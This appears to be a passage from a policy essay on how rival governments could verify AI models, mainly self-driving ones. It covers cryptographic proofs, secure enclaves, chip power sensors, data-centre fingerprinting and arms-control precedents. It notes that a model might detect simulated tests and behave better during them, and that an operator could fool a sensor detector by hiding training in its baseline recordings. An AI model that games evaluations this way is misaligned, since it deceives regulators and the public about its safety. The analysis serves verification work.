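An inspector may also want proof that a company tested the same model it sells, or that a data centre isn't secretly training another one.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or requiring trust in the hardware. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports producing such proofs in under a second for small models that work on tables of data. For models with tens of billions of weights, they still take too much computation to be practical, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a different kind of proof that takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but this proof reveals a substituted model only if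 that model behaves substantially differently from the original, and it doesn't cover training.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that signs a record of a model's training, linking the fingerprints of the dataset, the model and its test results. A foreign regulator could use such a record to confirm that a model came from a declared dataset held in Shanghai. But the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the dataset contained enough night driving, and the prototype handles only simple models.

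#### Detecting hidden training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but much of the hardware did not exist when the paper was written.

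In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has since tested a sensor, a current probe clamped to the power supply of a single AI chip. The probe recorded the current the chip drew while idle and while running a model, and a detector then flagged anything that looked different from those recordings. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

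To set its alarm threshold, the detector depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the detector completely missed one type of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would not have noticed the failure. A chip's operator could cause this by secretly training a model while the inspector made the recordings.

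Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that takes fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector receives only the fingerprints. Later the inspector picks some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would very probably expose it:

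$$1-(1-0.001)^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

The design lets each side monitor the other's equipment, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. The researchers haven't built the device, but they estimate that a small team could produce a demonstration in a few months.

These methods suit the largest general-purpose models better than driving models. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and a company adapting a driving model to local roads may need far fewer. Small facilities are also the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that as violations require less computing power, detecting hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable. Hidden training matters less for cars, because a driving model endangers the public only once it is on the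 road, where regulators can test it.

### Exchanging methods and incident summaries

Governments could exchange only their test methods and short descriptions of incidents, without seeking access to each other's systems. The description of the truck's rear lights in the Shenzhen example was one such incident description. The World Internet Conference's report proposes standard entries for the systems involved and for the type and severity of harm, and suggests that countries also share reports of near misses.

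The easiest way for a country to cheat is to not report incidents. The other side would then have to learn about them from the press, whistleblowers or crashes on its own roads. Few countries have much practice in sharing this information. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, about a quarter had relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had such systems for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

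### What the rules appear to allow

No regulator appears to have ruled on these designs, so the last two columns are inferences from the Chinese and American rules.

| Design | What crosses the border | Whom the recipient must trust | Chinese rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local inspectors | Test methods and scores | The other country's inspectors | Probably allowed, but giving stored records to an enforcement body needs permission | Probably allowed, except for methods under export control |
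| Inspectors on site | People and their notes | Their own inspectors, and the host not to stage the visit | Possible, but showing mapping data to foreigners needs approval | Difficult, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export |
| Enclave in the developer's country | Encrypted tests one way, results the other | Chip makers, the cloud provider and the agreed software | Probably allowed if only scores leave | Advanced American chips may need a licence for China |
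| Technical evidence | Fingerprints, proofs or sensor readings | The mathematics or the measuring devices | Unclear, although a fingerprint is neither footage nor weights | Probably allowed if it reveals no controlled technology |
| Summaries | Written descriptions | The government or company that writes them | Usually allowed, but not for undisclosed security flaws | Usually allowed |

Either government could remove most of these obstacles by granting permission. But passing a test under any of these designs would not by itself lift the American ban on Chinese automated driving systems.

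### Scoring a driving model in its home country

Suppose a Chinese carmaker wants to sell an automated car in Europe. Chinese and European regulators agree to test its driving model in Shanghai on 2,000 simulated scenarios:

1. A Chinese testing centre supplies 1,200 scenarios based on local roads. The European authority supplies 800 encrypted ones, with hazards such as ice, trams and moose. It invents the scenes so that they contain no real faces.
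2. The carmaker loads its weights into an enclave in Shanghai, and both authorities check the fingerprint of the test software.
3. The model drives through all the scenarios, and the software counts collisions and other errors.
4. The enclave releases 20 scores and a signed record that links them to the fingerprints of the weights and tests. It then deletes everything else.
5. The European authority takes cars from European dealers and checks whether their weights have the same fingerprint.

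Nobody could use the scores to smuggle out the model. Twenty three-digit scores contain about 200 bits of information, while a model with a billion 8-bit weights contains 8 billion bits. But the scores could encode a small secret, such as the location of a building, so the Chinese authorities would still want to read the test code.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that produces this kind of signed record for a small language model. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit. Their enclave had no AI chip, so processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Newer enclaves should be much cheaper, but no one appears to have publicly demonstrated the method with a driving model.

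#### What the test would catch

The European scenarios could show that the model drives badly on ice. The carmaker couldn't train on the scenarios beforehand because it would never see them. It also couldn't change the scores without invalidating the signature. If it sold cars with different weights, the fingerprints wouldn't match, provided the authority read the weights directly from the car's memory. Otherwise, a dishonest carmaker could program the car to report the right fingerprint.

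#### What it would miss

The test would miss most rare faults. Even if the model passed all 800 European scenarios, the authority could be 95% confident only that it fails fewer than about 0.37% of similar ones. If a fault appeared in one scenario in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once would be only 8%:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{800} \approx 0.08$$

The model might also recognise simulated images and drive more carefully during the test, just as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. A simulation also wouldn't reveal a dirty camera or a driver who takes over too slowly, so the authority would still need track and road tests before approval.

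Scores also don't show why failures happened. European engineers could look for the causes in their own scenarios, but they couldn't freely view the Chinese ones. The test would also provide no information about past crashes, and its result would apply only until the weights were next updated. Repeating the test should be easier than setting it up, because both sides would already have approved the software.

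### Arms inspection as a precedent

Rivals have verified arms control agreements without revealing everything to each other. The treaty that placed inspectors outside missile factories in Utah and Votkinsk also let them use a radiation detector to tell a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one without opening its container. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on such tests. The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to photograph each other from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A limited set of scores would similarly let each side know in advance how much the other could learn.

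Inspection agreements can also protect business secrets and allow surprise inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must protect commercial secrets it learns, and that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of any site in another member country.

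The comparison with arms inspection fails in several ways. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile, but the government can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and that suspicion of tampering alone could undermine an agreement.

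Arms control has also been slow and fragile. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency was founded, while a carmaker may update its driving model several times a year. Both the United States and Russia have left the Open Skies Treaty.

Cars are much easier to inspect than weapons in one respect. A European regulator can buy a Chinese car and drive it for a year, but American inspectors could not buy Soviet missiles. Commercial cars therefore need less intrusive inspection than missiles or unreleased AI models.

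### When tests reveal capabilities

Sharing tests can be dangerous. To find out what a model can do, evaluators look for ways to get its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became part of some models' standard instructions. Anyone trying to build a model with dangerous abilities can also use tests for those abilities to measure progress. In driving, an attacker could use a low score for parked trucks at night to work out how to cause a crash.

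Bucknall and colleagues, who support cooperation, suggest in reply that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers. Supporters also say that evaluators can keep their questions inside an enclave, release only a pass or fail result, and withhold their most powerful techniques.

Keeping those techniques secret makes the shared results less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current tests can't rule out a harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. If both governments hold back their best methods, the score they share may make a model look safer than it is. A rival can also learn from a "fail" on a cyberattack test, even without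 further details, that the model is worth stealing.

The replies work better for driving, because a car's abilities are hardly secret. Its maker advertises them, and anyone can film the car in traffic. Regulators could share most of their tests and scores while withholding the details of a fault until the carmaker had fixed it.
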